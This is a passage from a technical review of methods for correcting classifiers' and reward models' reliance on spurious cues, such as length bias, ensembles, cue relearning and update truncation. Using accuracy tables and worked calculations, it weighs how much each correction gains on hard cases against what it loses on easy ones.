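All of these corrections assume that a preference for length or formatting is a fault. It is a fault on RM-Bench, where correct and incorrect answers come in the same three styles, but RM-Bench never compares two correct answers. In real use, the longer of two correct answers may be better because it explains a step or covers an exception, and headings may make it easier to follow. Length is also informative for the harmless requests in Wang and colleagues' experiment, since an answer that helps is usually longer than a refusal.

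Fein and colleagues therefore require only that length not change the score when correctness stays the same, so that wordiness alone can't make a wrong answer win. This standard is clear for mathematics problems but harder to apply to open-ended writing, where the amount of detail is part of the quality.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overcorrection. In the first, the correction is too strong, and a weaker version will fix it. In the second, the feature carries real information about quality, so removing it can do harm that changing the strength generally won't repair. A developer can look for this by measuring response quality at several correction strengths.

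The best size for the bonus depends on how often the longer response is actually better. Under the assumptions behind the content and heuristic terms, the most accurate heuristic term is:

best heuristic term = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ (2 × content term)

As before, q is the share of easy cases. When q is 50%, the best heuristic term is zero. When q is 60%, which is typical of preference data, a model with a content term of 0.5 should have a heuristic term of about 0.4. By this standard, the original Gemma model's 0.67 is too high, the 0.23 from the main target is too low, and the 0.43 from the finer target is about right. If the RM-Bench accuracies carried over to data with 60% easy pairs, the three models would be right on 69.5%, 66.8% and 70.2% of pairs, respectively.

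The true share may be lower than 60%, because the labels are people's choices, and some people may have preferred longer responses without good reason. The share can also change during training. As a language model learns that long responses score well, it will write more of them whether or not the extra length helps, so length becomes a weaker sign of quality. A bonus that suits the original preference data can then be too large for the model's new responses. The developer needs a fresh sample of those responses, judged for quality, to set the bonus.

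## Keeping the gains while reducing the loss

How strongly a developer should correct for a cue depends on how often the cue will be right after deployment, which the developer often doesn't know during training. To get around this, the developer can keep both an ordinary and a debiased model and combine them. With unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting, the developer can also estimate how far to trust the cue there. Other methods edit a trained model or replace ordinary training.

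### Combining an ordinary and a debiased model

The ensemble that Kumar and colleagues tested works in two steps:

1. Divide each model's scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data like the training set, so that the model's average confidence matches its accuracy there.
2. Average the two models' probabilities and pick the most likely label.

The first step stops an overconfident model from outvoting the other. Without it, average out-of-distribution accuracy across 14 datasets was 73.1% instead of 74.7%.

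Eleven of the datasets have natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new region. For the other three (Waterbirds, CivilComments and MNLI with the negation cue), the out-of-distribution score is worst-group accuracy, so it mostly reflects inputs on which the cue is misleading. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Natural shifts: in-distribution | Natural shifts: out-of-distribution | Misleading cue: in-distribution | Misleading cue: worst group |
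|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 65.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 |
| Debiased | 86.8 | 72.3 | 87.0 | 83.2 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 | 89.0 | about 75 |

(The last figure follows from the ensemble's averages over 11 and 14 datasets.)

The ensemble beat both models on the natural shifts, but when the cue was misleading, its worst-group accuracy was about 8 points lower than the debiased model's. Kumar and colleagues proved that this pattern is expected if the two models' outputs are independent given the label. The ensemble then does at least as well as either model when the cue is absent or weaker, but its accuracy falls between theirs when the cue reverses.

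The earlier example, in which the core evidence was clear on only half of the inputs, shows why. An ensemble of a cue-only model and an evidence-only model would follow the evidence on the clear half and the cue on the unclear half. It would get about half of the hard cases right, more than the cue-only model but fewer than the evidence-only one. As before, using the cue this way raises overall accuracy only if more than 70% of cases are easy.

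Part of the benefit comes from combining any two models. On six of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared three kinds of pair:

| Pair | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary models | 90.7 | 68.8 |
| Two debiased models | 89.7 | 76.2 |
| One of each | 91.8 | 76.5 |

Replacing one of two debiased models with an ordinary one raised in-distribution accuracy by 2 points and barely changed out-of-distribution accuracy. This swap is worthwhile for someone who already planned to run two models.

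Using in-distribution accuracy to choose how much weight to give each of the two models lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy to 72.1%, because the model that uses the cue is often more accurate on in-distribution data. On CivilComments, one such weighting scored 60.3% on the worst group, close to the ordinary model's 56.8%.

#### Choosing one model for each group of inputs

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, used the more confident model instead of averaging the models' predictions. With two calibrated models and two possible labels, both methods always give the same answer. Their main version therefore sorts the test inputs into clusters of about 50 similar ones and uses the model with the higher average confidence for the whole cluster. Average confidence over a cluster is less noisy than confidence on a single input.

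They tested each method on mixtures ranging from no easy cases to all easy cases, and on each group separately. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in per cent, across all these tests.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87.2 | 79.4 | 81.4 |
| Best debiased model | 90.7 | 89.9 | 80.7 |
| Average of the models | 90.4 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| More confident model for each input | 90.4 | 88.1 | 81.9 |
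| More confident model for each cluster | 91.7 | 91.0 | 81.6 |

Clustering helped on the images but not on the sentence pairs, where the clusters did not match the groups that mattered.

Selecting by confidence fails when the shortcut model is confidently wrong, and Kumar and colleagues measured two such cases. On satellite data from Africa, the ordinary model was more confident than the debiased one (72% against 66%) but less accurate (56% against 60%). On the worst group in CivilComments, both models averaged about 80% confidence, but the ordinary model was 57% accurate and the debiased one 84%. Chen and colleagues warn against using the method when the cue is a protected attribute such as race or gender.

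### Relearning the cue from unlabelled inputs

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces a way to work out what the cue means in a new setting without labels. The training data must come from several settings in which the cue's reliability differs. The model can then separate stable features, which predict the label equally well everywhere, from unstable ones. In ColorMNIST, the digit's shape is stable and its colour is unstable. In a new setting, the method has four steps:

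1. Label the new inputs using only the stable features.
2. Train a small classifier to predict those labels from the unstable features.
3. Correct the classifier's probabilities for the mistakes in the first step.
4. Combine the corrected probability with the prediction from the stable features, by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

The third step uses this formula, where a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies of the first step's labels on inputs that truly have the label and on those that don't:

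true share = (share given the label + a₀ − 1) ÷ (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

Suppose shape gives the right answer 75% of the time, and only 10% of red digits in the new setting are below five. Labelling by shape would put 30% of the red digits below five, 7.5% correctly and 22.5% by mistake. The formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or 10%, which is the true share. Red is therefore strong evidence against "below five" in this setting, and the method can detect this even though nobody labelled any digits there. The method estimates a₁ and a₀ from the stable model's confidence, so that model has to be well calibrated.

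The table shows accuracy on ColorMNIST as colour goes from always matching the label, as it usually did in training, to never matching it.

| Digits whose colour matches (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Stable features only (%) | Relearned cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 100.0 |
| 90 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 90.5 |
| 70 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| 30 | 34.7 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
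| 10 | 16.4 | 69.6 | 88.7 |
| 0 | 7.6 | 69.4 | 98.9 |

The method got nearly every answer right when all the cases were easy and when all of them were hard, but it does not solve the problem of a few hard cases among many easy ones. When 90% of the digits matched, it was about as accurate as following colour alone, so it probably got most of the hard cases wrong. If those mistakes are especially harmful, using only the stable features may be better.

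The labels in the first step must not depend on the cue. When an ordinary model learned from its own predictions in each new setting, its accuracy rose to 100% where the cue matched every digit and fell to 0% where it matched none.

The method also assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. It can fail when they aren't, as an example with two coin flips shows. The first coin is the stable feature and the second is the cue. In one setting, the label is "yes" only if both coins land heads. In another, it is "yes" only if the first lands heads and the second tails. The cue has opposite meanings in the two settings, but no method could tell them apart without labels, because the inputs look identical and the first coin predicts the label equally well in both.

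The method can still improve accuracy when the condition is broken. In a synthetic task with dependent features, it scored 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for a model trained to use only stable features. On PACS, which tests object recognition in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, relearning raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the full method scored 90.3% on the new hospital, while ordinary training and stable-feature training both scored 90.2%. A lower learning rate and earlier stopping helped far more, having already raised the latter two from about 70%. The ColorMNIST results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned every method on labelled data from the test setting, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

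### Changing the predictions of a finished model

A developer who knows the cue and can edit it in the input doesn't have to change the model. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes one copy of each input for every value of the cue and averages the model's predictions over the copies.

One of their tasks is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The cue is whether the user says the solution is correct, says it is incorrect, or says they are unsure. If a model puts the probability that a solution is correct at 90%, 30% and 60% in these three cases, the averaged answer is 60% whichever opinion the user actually gave.

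Matton and colleagues tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, with and without fine-tuning on data in which the cue was right 95% of the time. In the test data, the cue was wrong 95% of the time. The second task was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals using their biographies, with gender as the cue. The table gives the AUC, which for the maths task is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one.

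| Method | Maths: fine-tuned | Maths: not fine-tuned | Occupation: fine-tuned | Occupation: not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.113 | 0.271 | 0.762 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.609 | 0.913 | 0.792 |
| Weights from text probability | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.930 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | | 0.938 | |

Averaging did about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, without any labelled examples. The third row weights each copy by how probable the model finds its text. These weights are the best possible if those probabilities match the training data, which is less likely if fine-tuning covered only the labels. In that case, the AUC on occupations was 0.814 with these weights and 0.945 with equal ones. Matton and colleagues provide checks for choosing between the two weightings without labels. Equal weights rank inputs as well as the best weights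 do, but the resulting probabilities may be off, so the developer may need to adjust the threshold.

These tests consist almost entirely of hard cases, but the method's design implies a loss on easy ones. In the maths task, the edits change only the user's opinion, so the averaged prediction can't depend on which opinion the user gave. This prevents harm from misleading opinions but also discards the information in reliable ones. With equal weights, the fine-tuned models' AUC would stay near 0.70 even on data where the user is usually right. On data like the training set, the opinion alone would give an AUC of 0.95.

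The method also fails if an edit changes the core evidence along with the cue. Replacing an opinion is simple, but reducing the word overlap between two sentences means rewriting one of them, which could change whether the first implies the second.

#### Truncating the fine-tuning update

A developer with access to the weights can edit the change that fine-tuning made to them. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, propose this procedure:

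1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights.
2. Split each resulting matrix into simple components, ordered from largest to smallest (a singular value decomposition).
3. Keep the largest 5–20% of the components, discard the rest, and add the result back to the original weights.

Sun and Troitskii tested the method on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four tasks: MNLI, FEVER, CivilComments and Quora Question Pairs. In all 12 combinations, it narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard cases by 23% to 68% and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points. Discarding random components or the largest ones worked worse than discarding the smallest. They suggest that fine-tuning stores the main task in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

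The small drop in overall accuracy can hide a larger loss on easy cases, because the test sets weight easy and hard cases equally. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right. If truncation halves the gap and leaves the average at 80%, the new accuracies are 85% and 75%. The easy loss equals the hard gain, so the break-even share of easy cases is 50%. If the average falls by 2 points, the accuracies are 83% and 73%, and the break-even share is 30%. A user with mostly easy cases could therefore lose more accuracy than the drop in the test average.

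Truncation also can't separate the task from the shortcut if fine-tuning taught only the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii created such a case by adding a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones. As they discarded more of the update, accuracy rose from about 51% to 87% and the gap disappeared, but only because the model was returning to its original state. Some of the improvement on the other tasks may have the same cause, so a developer should test the original model too. The developer also needs labelled easy and hard cases to decide how many components to keep.

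Like the edits to reward models, truncation is easy to undo.

### Training a different kind of classifier

An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier learns how probable each input is for each label, then picks the label that makes the input most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained both kinds from scratch. Their generative classifiers were image generators for pictures and a small language model for text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns show worst-group accuracy or, for Camelyon17, accuracy on images from a new hospital.

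| Dataset | In-distribution: ordinary | In-distribution: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, both scores improved, so there was no trade-off. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost 10.8 points in distribution and gained 8.1 on the worst group. For the gain to offset the loss, an extra 57% of inputs would have to come from that group, compared with 6% on CelebA.

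Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a steadier training signal. Once an ordinary classifier can solve the easy examples with the cue, its loss on them is nearly zero and it learns little more from them. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it keeps learning from every example. On CivilComments, training the same kind of network to predict both the text and the label, without making the text depend on the label, left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, which supports the importance of the generative objective.

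Generative classifiers do worse when the core evidence is noisy. Li and colleagues compared simple linear versions of generative and ordinary classifiers on artificial data. With reliable core evidence, the generative version had almost no gap between easy and hard cases. When they made that evidence four times as variable, it did worse than the ordinary version both in and out of distribution. Image generators are also very slow when used as classifiers, because they must process each image many times for each possible label.

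#### Larger and better pre-trained models

Good pre-training can achieve much of the same benefit. The ordinary Camelyon17 model in the relearning experiments, which was pre-trained on a large image collection, scored 90.2%, nearly matching the 90.8% of the generative classifier, which had no pre-training. The comparison is rough because the relearning group tuned its models on another unfamiliar hospital, while Li and colleagues used only in-distribution data.

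Fine-tuning can also destroy robustness that a model already had. Kumar and colleagues based one of their pairs on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The ordinary version was fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and the other version was not fine-tuned at all.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Artistic renditions (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 52.4 | 40.5 |
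| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 68.4 | 77.5 | 48.2 |
| Average of the two, uncalibrated | 82.1 | 77.5 | 52.0 |

Averaging the original model with the retrained one avoided the loss on all three tests. Language models can behave similarly. In Matton and colleagues' occupation task, fine-tuning on skewed data lowered the uncorrected AUC from 0.762 to 0.271. But pre-trained models aren't always free of shortcuts, since the same models already followed the user's opinion on maths problems before fine-tuning.

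Size alone seems to help much less. Li and colleagues found that going from a 50-layer to a 152-layer ordinary classifier did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds. In the reward models that Wang and colleagues retrained with their main target, the break-even share was also similar across sizes, at 47% with 2 billion parameters, 50% with 9 billion and 46% with 27 billion. By contrast, BERT lost far less than the older InferSent under the same debiasing training, which suggests that the loss depends on how well a model can already use the core evidence.

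### A worked choice between two models

Chen and colleagues' Waterbirds results show that the best choice depends on the user. They debiased their model with JTT, a method that trains a second time with extra weight on examples the first model got wrong.

| Group | Ordinary (%) | Debiased (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: landbird on land | 96.7 | 93.0 |
| Easy: waterbird on water | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Hard: landbird on water | 76.1 | 86.8 |
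| Hard: waterbird on land | 76.8 | 87.6 |

With the two groups in each half weighted equally, debiasing lowers accuracy on easy cases from 98.0% to 94.2% and raises accuracy on hard cases from 76.5% to 87.2%. Overall accuracy stays the same if easy cases make up 10.7 ÷ (10.7 + 3.8), or 74%, of the total.

Suppose one user photographs birds in their usual habitats, so 95% of the pictures are easy. Another user works at a harbour, where half of the pictures are easy.

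| Model | 95% easy | 50% easy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 87.2% |
| Debiased | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| Selection by cluster | about 97% | about 92% |

The first user should keep the ordinary model and the second should switch. The last row assumes that selection scores 0.7 points below the best model in every group, which is the average gap Chen and colleagues measured. Selection suits a developer who has to serve both users or can't estimate the share, but it requires running more than one model and collecting enough pictures to form clusters.

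If the share is close to 74%, the choice between the two single models hardly affects overall accuracy, which differs by only about half a point at 70% or 78%. The choice could then depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Counting each mistake on a hard case three times, as in the earlier example, raises the break-even share to 89%. The debiased model is then better at both 70% and 78%, but the first user is still better off with the ordinary one.
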